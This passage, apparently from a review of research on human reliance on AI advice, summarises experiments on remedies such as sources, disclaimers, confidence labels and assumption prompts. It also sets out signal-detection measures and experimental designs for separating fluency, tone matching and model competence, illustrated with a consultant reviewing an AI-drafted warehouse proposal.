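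Suppose that two drafts in ten are flawed but the manager learns of only a quarter of the flaws. The manager will then estimate the model's error rate at 5% instead of 20%. With the figures used earlier, a perfect check saves more time than it takes whenever more than one draft in fifteen, or about 7%, is flawed. The manager would therefore stop checking, although each check takes 20 minutes and saves an hour on average. Since checks are one of the main ways to discover flaws, the manager would then discover even fewer.

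Learning when to distrust a model gets harder as models improve. If 2% of drafts are flawed, a manager who reads 30 and later finds out whether each one was flawed still has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of having seen no flawed drafts. That manager would be right to trust the model more, but would have had no practice at recognising its mistakes. Jones's students, by contrast, saw four errors in a row, a far stronger signal than a good model is likely to give.

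*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals grew to trust a system over time while knowing that it was imperfect. The findings suggested that their trust depended on the system's performance, transparency and consistency, and on their own values. Users can easily observe consistency from day to day, but a model can also make the same error consistently, such as always leaving out trucking costs.

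Researchers know least about work like the memo, partly because it is hard to study. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants saw the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's answer after every trial. Without this feedback, a change in their beliefs about the AI could have reflected uncertainty about the task or about their own accuracy. The paper leaves tasks with subjective or unverifiable answers to future work.

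Most memos mix the two kinds of task. Nobody can know yet whether closing a warehouse is the right strategy, but the manager can check the $400,000 against the client's current freight bills in an afternoon and learn something about how the model handles costs.

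## What helps users rely on AI advice only when it is right?

Few people have time to check every figure in every draft, so researchers have tested additions to the AI's answer or to the software around it, such as warnings, links to sources and questions that users must answer before they go on. Many of these additions lead people to accept wrong advice less often, but so would anything that discouraged them from using AI at all.

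A useful remedy lowers acceptance of wrong advice more than it lowers acceptance of correct advice, which raises discernment, the difference between the two acceptance rates. If a warning cuts acceptance of flawed drafts by 20 percentage points and of sound drafts by 5, discernment rises by 15 points.

Even a remedy that passes may not be worth using when errors are rare. If 95 of 100 drafts are sound, this warning makes people reject almost five more sound drafts for each extra flawed one they reject. The warning is then worth using only if sending out a flawed draft does about five times as much harm as discarding a sound one. That may well be true for a client proposal, but probably not for a routine email.

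### Warnings, highlighting and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, applied this kind of test to three remedies. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw the advice unchanged, while others saw it with a disclaimer, with highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty, or as guidance that left out the answer.

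The remedies reduced overreliance, but they generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to rely on the right source, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the weakest effect on reliance, perhaps because a model's uncertainty about which word to use doesn't always reflect uncertainty about the fact. Withholding the answer helped people keep their own correct answers, but they took significantly longer. With that remedy, the consulting manager would get no draft, only a list of things to consider when closing a warehouse.

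The disclaimer partly worked in this experiment, but in the earlier experiments a warning icon and a disclaimer left trust unchanged. Those experiments measured trust, whereas this one measured whether participants changed their answers. Participants in this experiment had also worked out their own answer first, so a reminder to check may have led them to reconsider their original reasoning.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

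Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a remedy that passes. In their preregistered experiment, 308 US adults answered eight obscure two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. Each came with a reply from a fictitious model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers independently varied whether the reply included an explanation and whether it included three clickable sources. The share of participants who gave the same answer as Theta was:

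| Theta's reply | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discernment starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot answered wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones. The changes between rows matter more than the discernment scores themselves.

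Sources made people agree with Theta more when it was right and less when it was wrong, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations raised people's confidence. Explanations increased agreement more for right answers than for wrong ones, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases.

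Explanations can still be useful. When an answer already had sources, adding an explanation raised agreement by 6.5 points when Theta was right and by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, omitting the explanation is better only when the AI is right less than 57% of the time (8.7 / 15.2). With an AI that is right 90% of the time, omitting the explanation is better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about seven times as bad as rejecting a right one.

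Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When people did open one, they rejected 37.0% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but left them closed. They also accepted more of its right answers (81.7% versus 74.8%). Participants chose whether to open sources, so these differences may arise because more careful people opened them more often.

Links can also reassure people who don't follow them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although more of those answers were also correct. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant ones might raise confidence without improving accuracy.

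People also accept fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicts itself. Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil, for example, gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, 83.3% with a consistent one, and about 73% with no explanation, so the contradictions did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect.

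This covers only wrong answers, because none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. A contradiction in an otherwise sound explanation might lead people to reject a right answer. The contradictions also occurred naturally in three of the twelve wrong explanations, so those questions may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions, but they didn't build or test it. It would not help with the consulting manager's draft, which leaves out the trucking costs without contradicting itself.

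Users can also ask the AI to justify or reconsider its answer. In a preliminary study, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". Participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The study was small, but it gives little reason to think that questioning the model can replace looking something up.

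### Showing how confident the AI is

A label that shows the AI's confidence is quicker to use than a source. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the designs used right answers and half used wrong ones, such as advice to water the plant every day.

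Four formats signalled high or low confidence: a text label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, and source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". A fifth format showed source icons alone, and a control group saw no indicator. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

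On a five-point scale, people rated answers with a high-confidence signal as only slightly more accurate than those with a low-confidence signal (3.77 against 3.62). They rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the signal affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. A high-confidence signal raised belief in wrong answers about as much as in right ones.

That last result comes from an experiment that paired both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers, so the signal carried no information about correctness. The result therefore doesn't show that confidence signals are useless. If the two effects simply add up, a signal that was always accurate would widen the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers from 0.15 points to about 0.3, and one that was always misleading would close it. So even perfect labels would have changed these ratings only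 modestly, although people might pay more attention to labels that had proved reliable.

After participants learned the truth, the format no longer affected their trust. Their trust depended on whether the chatbot had been right, rising by 0.45 points on average if it had and falling by 1.42 if it had not. Trust fell more when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident mistake harshly because it breaks the expectation its confidence created. But trust in high-confidence answers also tended to start higher, so it had further to fall.

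In interviews, eight AI users also interpreted confidence labels in different ways. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Labels meant to help users decide when to check an answer could therefore lead some to skip checks they need to make.

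The experiment measured people's opinions of a screenshot, not whether they relied on the advice. Steyvers and colleagues got better results with wording that matched the model's internal confidence, which did help predict whether an answer was correct.

### Questions to answer before accepting a draft

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can proceed. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis interrupts habit. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on writing tasks in which the AI produced a plan and then a draft based on that plan.

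They gave 214 people in the UK and the US five tasks, including analysing product reviews, tidying up council minutes and summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. The other two were sound, so the experiment could measure both overreliance and underreliance. Before giving written feedback on the draft, participants did one of four things:

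- With the assumptions question, they picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed.
- With the what-if question, they chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both questions.
- A control group clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions question looks well suited to the warehouse draft. If asked what the $400,000 saving assumes, the manager might realise that it depends on trucking costs staying the same. One interviewee in the study, who had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, used the question to spot that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. But participants could choose from a list of assumptions that GPT-4o had written, and a model that leaves trucking costs out of a draft may also leave them out of the list.

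People who got the assumptions question had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance. Their overreliance was significantly lower than the what-if group's but not the control group's, and underreliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. The difference between the assumptions and what-if groups may be partly due to the what-if question increasing overreliance.

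A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, exactly reverses the main ranking. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if question. It also reverses the finding that people did worse on flawed drafts than on sound ones. This may be because the analysis counted mistakes instead of correct judgements. The difference between the assumptions group and the control group was not significant after correction (p = 0.33), whichever group did better.

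Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to what helped. They rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly improve their judgements. Ghosh and colleagues report that in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people often found the forcing designs that reduced overreliance most frustrating to use. Forcing designs may also become less effective with repetition. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing made people defer to the AI more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians.

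### Showing writers how much they have borrowed

A tool could show writers how much the AI has influenced their text, instead of questioning the draft. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) first measured that influence. They had 47 people write an analysis of an O. Henry short story and retell its ending from another character's point of view. Each person received an AI suggestion for one of the two tasks, either a complete analysis or an outline for the retelling.

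One of their measures was the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Two people who write about the same story will share some words anyway, so the researchers also compared the suggestion with texts by people who had not seen it. For the analysis, word overlap with the suggestion was 0.104 among writers who had not seen it and 0.128 among those who had (p = 0.003). If the two texts each contained 100 different words, shared words would rise from about 19 to 23. Similarity in structure and sentiment also rose, but similarity in meaning did not rise significantly. For the retelling, only sentiment moved significantly closer to the suggestion. An outline may leave writers more freedom than a full answer, though the difference could also come from the task.

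These figures show influence, not overreliance, because the researchers had checked that the suggestions contained no errors. Borrowing from a sound suggestion may improve a text.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor where writers paste in any AI text they have used, and bars show how closely their draft resembles it. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One worked to make the bars go down, while another decided there was room to rely on the AI more. Welzel and Vincent call the follow-up a "design provocation", and it had no comparison group, so it can't show that the editor changes how people write. Similarity also doesn't indicate whether a claim is true, so the manager could rewrite every sentence of the proposal, bring the bars close to zero and still send the client the wrong savings figure.

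### What the remedies cost

Several remedies from the experiments described earlier belong in the same comparison. The table gives each one's result on the test and what it asks of people:

| Remedy | Result | Cost in time or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | Passed | 11 seconds more per question when the AI was right, 30 when it was wrong |
| Explanations (Kim and colleagues) | Failed, since people accepted more wrong answers | No significant extra time |
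| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Passed on logic questions only | A line to read |
| Withheld answer (Bo and colleagues) | Failed overall | Significantly more time |
| Confidence signals (Warren and colleagues) | No better discernment in ratings; reliance not tested | A label to read; extra time not reported |
| Assumptions question (Ghosh and colleagues) | Not clearly better than no question | An extra exercise for each draft, though overall workload ratings were no higher |
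| Similarity bars (Welzel and Vincent) | Built, but not tested for reliance | Pasting in the AI text; time not measured |
| Early-draft label (Atlassian) | Reviewers more willing to criticise; detection of flaws not reported | A line for the author to add, and time for reviewers to comment |
| Verification button (Liao and Sundar) | Less trust in false answers among those who clicked; no true answers tested | A click and some reading |
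| Feedback with payment (Shaw and Nave) | Passed | 20 cents and a lottery entry per correct answer, and somebody who knows the answer |

Sources and feedback worked best, and both gave people information from outside the AI's answer. The assumptions question and the similarity bars only drew attention to what was already on the page, which helps if the user knows enough to see what is wrong with it. In the manager's case, the closest equivalent to a source would be a link from the $400,000 figure to the client's rent and freight records. None of these experiments tested such links in a professional document.

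Kim and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of how much sources help. Suppose a user asks 100 questions, the AI gets 90 right, and each answer comes with sources but no explanation. The sources would add about 22 minutes in total, and the user would accept five or six more right answers and one fewer wrong one. That is little extra time for the benefit, but the user would still accept nearly seven of the ten wrong answers.

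## Which experiments can separate fluency, matching and competence?

Users may accept a wrong answer because it is fluent, because its tone matches their own, or because the model is usually right. Plainer wording would help in the first case and a neutral tone in the second, but neither would help in the third. Researchers can tell these causes apart only if they vary one while holding the others constant.

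### How the causes get mixed up

Suppose a consulting firm switches to a newer model, and its managers go from accepting 60% of drafts to 80%. The newer model writes better and is right more often, so the firm can't tell whether the managers responded to the prose or to the quality of the advice. Any comparison between a weak model and a strong one has this problem.

Using one model with two tones doesn't fully separate tone from competence, because changing a model's tone can also change what it tells people. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that several models given extra training in a warmer style had failure rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. The warm versions more often promoted conspiracy theories, got facts wrong and gave poor medical advice, although their general capabilities were about the same. If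 people trusted such a model less, the cause could be its warmth or its mistakes.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) argues that the extra training itself may reduce reliability, because it uses text unlike what the model learned from before. The paper tests this with a control model trained on the same conversations without the warm rewriting. In the earlier study, models trained to be colder stayed as reliable or improved, which is some evidence against this explanation. The dispute hardly matters for an experiment on readers, because the two versions would differ in accuracy as well as tone whatever the cause.

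It is safer to have a model rewrite one finished answer in another style. But Belem and colleagues showed that rewriting often makes a claim sound more certain. This distortion consistently increased when the model always chose its most likely next word, a setting researchers might use to make the rewrites reproducible. Somebody therefore has to compare the two versions claim by claim.

Other problems come from what researchers measure. A group that gets only wrong advice, like one in Jones and colleagues' study, can't show whether users calibrate their trust. Researchers who collected only ratings would have missed the effect of tailoring on how investors ranked stocks.

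### The same content in different styles

*LLM or Human?* (2026) comes close to varying style alone. Participants compared three abstracts of the same research paper: the original, a version edited by a language model, and one a model wrote from the full paper. Some participants knew who had written each abstract, while others had to guess. Comparing the original with the edited version isolates style better, because a model writing from the full paper may report different findings.

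If the content is the same, any difference in trust comes from the style or from what readers infer from it about the author. But the comparison doesn't show whether style makes people worse at judging drafts, because when all the drafts are sound, accepting more of them is an improvement.

Researchers need to show readers both sound and flawed advice, each in fluent and plain wording. The Radboud experiment compared only two of these four combinations, a fluent falsehood and a curt truth. With all four, researchers can measure how well readers tell sound advice from flawed advice in each style. They also need to test many different errors. A wrong date and a missing cost are not equally easy to spot, so a result from one error may not hold for another.

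Live conversations are harder to control than documents. In the stock experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the AI defended its assigned ranking in every session, but people exchanged fewer messages with it when it matched their tone (11.5 on average, against 12.7) and when it tailored its arguments (11.6 against 12.6). The effect of tailoring on rankings remained after adjustment for message count, but a fixed text would have made that adjustment unnecessary.

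Researchers also have to check that participants notice the change in the assistant's behavior. In Sun and Wang's experiment, participants rated the assistant that came to agree with them as only somewhat more adaptable than the one that stayed balanced (4.58 versus 4.01). With a difference that small, a null result can mean that the change was too subtle to have an effect.

### Planted errors and a group without AI

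Even when researchers mix sound drafts with drafts that contain planted errors, a missed error could mean either that the draft made the reviewer careless or that the reviewer didn't know enough to spot it.

A group that does the task without AI shows how often people make the same error on their own. Suppose 40% of consultants forget the trucking costs when they work alone, and 70% leave them out when they review a draft that omits them. The draft then accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. This comparison measures the effect of the whole draft, so it doesn't show whether the fluency, the tone or just the presence of a ready-made answer caused the increase.

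Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, collected ten datasets in which people made decisions with and without AI advice, over 41,000 decisions in all. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Their estimates imply that advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the net gain was

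0.77 × 5.5 − 0.23 × 5.3 ≈ 3 points.

If all the advice had been wrong, researchers would have seen only the loss, and they needed a group working alone to measure either effect. The advice in these datasets was a label or a probability, so the figures include no effect of fluent prose.

Researchers can also add a placebo text. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations helped language models, standing in for human readers, judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations raised confidence but did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. Placebo explanations, which did not explain the forecast in question, also raised confidence, so the researchers concluded that the presence of text mattered more than its content. The result may not hold for people, but the same control would work with human reviewers and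 would show whether fluent text reassures a consultant even when it is unrelated to the figures beside it.

### Telling sound from flawed, and being ready to accept

A reviewer may accept more of the flawed drafts because they are worse at telling flawed drafts from sound ones, or because they have become readier to accept any draft. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

The theory assumes that each draft gives the reviewer an impression of how sound it is. Sound drafts make a better impression on average, but some flawed drafts look better than some sound ones. The reviewer accepts a draft if the impression is above a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of sound and flawed drafts, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages.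 A negative criterion means the reviewer leans towards accepting.

Berger and colleagues apply the theory to AI advice by treating the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. If *H* and *F* are the rates of each, the standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

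The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Here is an invented example with plain and fluent drafts:

| | Plain drafts | Fluent drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Flawed drafts accepted | 30% | 60% |
| Discernment | 50 points | 30 points |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.16 | −0.77 |

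For the fluent drafts, *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.6) is 0.25. The difference between them is 1.03, and minus half their sum is −0.77.

Fluent wording made these reviewers more willing to accept drafts and worse at telling sound ones from flawed ones. If it had only made them more willing, their sensitivity would have stayed at 1.37, and accepting 90% of the sound drafts would have meant accepting 47% of the flawed ones. Discernment would have dropped from 50 points to 43 without any loss of skill. The remaining drop, from 43 points to 30, comes from lower sensitivity.

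The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A warning might persuade reviewers to be as strict with fluent drafts as with plain ones, so that they again accepted only 80% of the sound drafts. But because they are worse at telling sound drafts from flawed ones when the wording is fluent, they would still accept 43% of the flawed drafts, compared with 30% when the wording is plain. To close that gap, they would need something that helps them see the flaws, such as the client's freight records.

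Lower discernment doesn't always lead to more mistakes. If 80% of the drafts are sound, reviewers in this example make the right decision on 78% of plain drafts and 80% of fluent ones. They do better on fluent drafts whenever more than three in four are sound, because the extra sound drafts they accept then outnumber the extra flawed ones. Berger and colleagues' model similarly shows that when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, accepting its advice more readily tends to improve results. The percentages in this example count both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a consultant who could lose a client over a flawed draft would consider accepting one worse than rejecting a sound one.

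In Berger and colleagues' data, people instead followed too little of the AI's advice. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a sensitivity of about 0.43, which means they were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a criterion of about +0.63, which means they were reluctant to switch. Users of a chatbot may well behave differently, because these people had already committed to an answer and the advice came without persuasive prose.

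Some experiments use a ratio instead. In their test of disclaimers and highlighting, Bo and colleagues divided the rate at which people switched to correct advice by the rate at which they switched to wrong advice, so a score of 1 means people could not tell the two apart. On the same kind of measure, the plain drafts in the example score 2.7 and the fluent ones 1.5. We cannot tell from a ratio how much of the difference comes from a shift in the criterion.

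Signal detection also needs a reasonable number of drafts per person. A reviewer who accepts every sound draft has a hit rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. With this correction, a reviewer who accepts four sound drafts out of four gets 4.5/5, or 90%. With only four drafts, the score depends heavily on the correction.

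### Sham tailoring

A draft may persuade the manager because it fits, or because the manager believes the model wrote it for them. Sham tailoring tests only the effect of that belief. Everyone reads the same text, but researchers tell some people that the AI tailored it to them and others that it is general advice.

No published experiment with a language model's advice appears to have separated fluency, matching and competence. The MIT thesis experiment with fictitious investment predictions came close, but everyone who read the predictions thought they were personal.

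Two studies outside language models tested the effect of telling people that a system was tailored to them. *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* reports an experiment in which 102 adults received painful heat on the forearm while a machine supposedly delivered a current to reduce the pain. Those told that the machine was personalised to their genetics and physiology reported more relief than those told that it worked for people in general. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles, and some read that an AI was adjusting the difficulty by watching them through their webcam. They rated their performance more highly than people who expected no help, but the two groups' errors did not differ significantly. If a "written for you" label works in the same way, it will raise ratings of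 a draft without changing how many flaws reviewers catch.

Experiments on other labels suggest that the wording matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot about a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot had no label and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points. Nearly everyone (97.8%) remembered the label, so they had not overlooked it. But a label disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade did reduce persuasion. Perhaps people use a label only when it tells them something they had not assumed.

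A sham experiment should record decisions as well as ratings. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI, but relied on it just as much. Researchers can also remove the label, as Jones and colleagues did when they called both human and AI advisers "an advisor".

### Yoked controls

A yoked control keeps the text fixed and changes who reads it. The AI writes a draft for one manager, and the researchers show the same draft, errors included, to that manager and to another one. If managers accept drafts written for them more often than drafts written for somebody else, the fit between draft and reader must be the reason.

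This strict version also seems to be missing from research on AI advice for professionals, but several experiments on persuasion come close. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested political messages written by GPT-4 on 8,587 US adults. Each participant read a message based on their own age, party and other details, a message based on incorrect details, a message written without personal details, or no message at all. The group given incorrect details was included to check that any effect came from the fit and not from something else about tailored messages.

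Compared with no message, the average increase in support was 4.8 percentage points with correct details, 3.1 with incorrect ones and 6.2 with none. These figures split the effect of tailoring in two:

correct − none = (correct − incorrect) + (incorrect − none)

−1.4 = 1.7 − 3.1.

Matching the text to the reader may have helped slightly, by 1.7 points, while writing for a particular kind of reader hurt by 3.1 points. Only the second difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016), and results varied a lot by issue. On support for NATO, correct details did much better than incorrect ones (5.6 against 1.0), but on digital privacy, whether the details were correct made no difference. Without the group that got incorrect details, the researchers could have reported only that tailoring had no detectable benefit.

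The untailored group matters just as much. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed participants short cancer-charity appeals written by either people or GPT-4.5. The appeals were generic, written for the reader's own demographic group, or written for the opposite one. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for young, non-religious, left-leaning women. Other participants received that same appeal as their matched version, so the mismatched condition is a yoked control at the level of groups.

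In the second experiment, with 642 people, participants rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's appeals at 4.93 out of 7 when they were matched to the reader, 4.94 when they were generic and 4.55 when they were mismatched. Compared with generic appeals, mismatching lowered the ratings and matching made almost no difference. Matching did raise donations, though. Averaged over human and AI writers, people gave 13.7% of their ten-cent bonus in response to matched appeals, compared with 11.1% for generic and 11.0% for mismatched ones. In the first experiment, however, matched appeals brought in no more money than generic ones.

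Choosing the opposite group also makes the mismatch as jarring as possible. A draft written for another consultant at the same firm would be much closer to the reader's own taste. The marketing experiment that gave some people an assistant with a stranger's profile had this milder mismatch, but each person had a different conversation, so the text was not fixed.

Researchers can use the same control to test models without human readers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives a model 3,298 test prompts under 13 conditions, including a matching user profile, a mismatched one, no profile, and a long preceding analytical conversation. Comparing these conditions can show whether a model becomes more sycophantic because of who the user is or merely because it has a profile or a long chat to draw on, but not how a user would react.

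Yoked controls are better for testing tone than for testing tailoring. Writing a draft in another manager's style doesn't change the advice. But a draft tailored to another manager, such as one that starts work in March because that manager's team is free then, may be bad advice for the manager reading it, who would then be right to reject it.

### An experiment with consulting proposals

An experiment on a professional task could combine these designs. Suppose 300 working consultants each review 16 short client proposals, with the client's figures available to check the claims. Each proposal has a sound version and a flawed one. For example, the sound version might include trucking costs when estimating the savings from a warehouse change, while the flawed version omits them. Experienced consultants confirm beforehand which version of each proposal is sound.

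The researchers write the correct and incorrect versions of each proposal in both fluent and plain wording. They collect writing samples from the consultants, have a model adapt each draft to one consultant's tone, and show the adapted draft to that consultant and to another who writes differently. This makes eight combinations of fluency, matching and correctness. Each consultant sees two proposals in each combination and never sees the same proposal twice.

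Fluency and matching are hard to separate because people may find text in their own style easier to read. Researchers could vary fluency through grammar, word order and the links between sentences, and vary matching through formality, warmth and punctuation. Other readers would then check that all versions of a proposal make the same claims with the same certainty.

The consultants accept, correct or reject each proposal, and earn a bonus for the right decision. Editing a flawed proposal but leaving the flaw in counts as acceptance. The consultants rate the drafts only after making all their decisions. Another group prepares recommendations from the same figures without AI, which shows how often consultants make these mistakes by themselves.

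The competing explanations predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Only competence matters | Consultants accept more sound drafts than flawed ones, by the same margin in every style |
| Fluency makes people readier to accept | They accept more fluent drafts of both kinds; *c* falls and *d′* stays the same |
| Fluency hides errors | Acceptance rises most for flawed drafts; *d′* falls |
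| Fluency makes errors easier to see | *d′* rises |
| Matching makes people readier to accept | They accept more drafts in their own style than in another person's; *c* falls and *d′* stays the same |
| Matching hides errors | *d′* is lower for drafts in their own style |
| Matching works only by making text easier to read | Matching matters for plain drafts but much less for fluent ones |
| Style affects only liking | Ratings change and decisions don't |

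Several of these could be true at once. In the signal detection example, fluency both hid errors and made people more willing to accept advice. The experiment would make reviewers warier than they are at work, because half of its proposals are flawed. That should affect the criterion more than sensitivity, so comparisons between styles are more reliable than absolute acceptance rates.

### Why the sample has to be large

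Most of the interesting predictions are interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. "Fluency hides errors" is an interaction between fluency and correctness. In the earlier example, fluent wording raised acceptance by 10 points for sound drafts and 30 points for flawed ones. The average effect is 20 points, and the interaction, 30 − 10, is also 20 points.

The interaction is much harder to detect than the average effect, although the two are the same size. Researchers estimate the average effect from all the drafts, but the interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half of the data. Its margin of error is therefore twice as wide, and halving it takes four times as many judgements. With the rates in the example, an experiment would need about 140 independent judgements for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect and about 550 for the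 interaction.

To learn whether fluency hides errors more effectively when the tone also matches, researchers have to compare two such interactions, one with matching tone and one without. Detecting a difference of 20 points between them would take about 2,200 judgements, and detecting one of 10 points would take about 8,800. The consulting experiment would produce 4,800, enough to detect a difference of about 14 points, or an interaction between two of the factors of about 7 points. These estimates treat every judgement as independent, but consultants differ from one another and so do proposals, so researchers often simulate the whole experiment before running it. Caffier and colleagues did this and found that they needed 750 people reading six appeals each to have about an 85% chance of detecting a small interaction.

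The stock experiment had fewer participants, 240, which was enough to find a large effect of tailoring but not to determine whether matching the tone changed that effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a factor of 0.23 to 1.94, so matching could have cut tailoring's odds ratio by three-quarters or almost doubled it.

Even the average effect of matching may be small. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* used simulated responses to estimate that about 2.5 percentage points more people would find AI-written political advertisements persuasive if the advertisements fitted their personalities perfectly rather than moderately. Detecting an average effect of that size on acceptance would take around 12,500 judgements, so the consulting experiment could rule out a large effect of matching but would probably miss one this small.

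### The main designs

| Design | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed | Use with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content in different styles | The effect of wording on trust or acceptance | Better judgement and greater readiness to accept | *LLM or Human?*, approximately |
| Style crossed with correctness | Whether style changes discernment | The effect of style and the kind of error, if there are few errors | Kim and colleagues, for explanations |
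| Planted errors | Whether reviewers catch a known flaw | Carelessness and lack of knowledge | Biro and colleagues |
| A group without AI | The total effect of having the advice | Fluency, tone and the advice itself | Marcoccia and colleagues |
| Sham tailoring | The belief that advice is tailored | Nothing about the belief, but it doesn't test real tailoring | None found |
| Yoked control | The fit between a text and its reader | A benefit of matching and a penalty for mismatching, unless there is also a generic version | Hackenburg and Margetts and Caffier and colleagues, approximately |
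| Fluency, matching and correctness crossed | Each effect and how they combine | Small interactions and chance, unless the sample is very large | None found |
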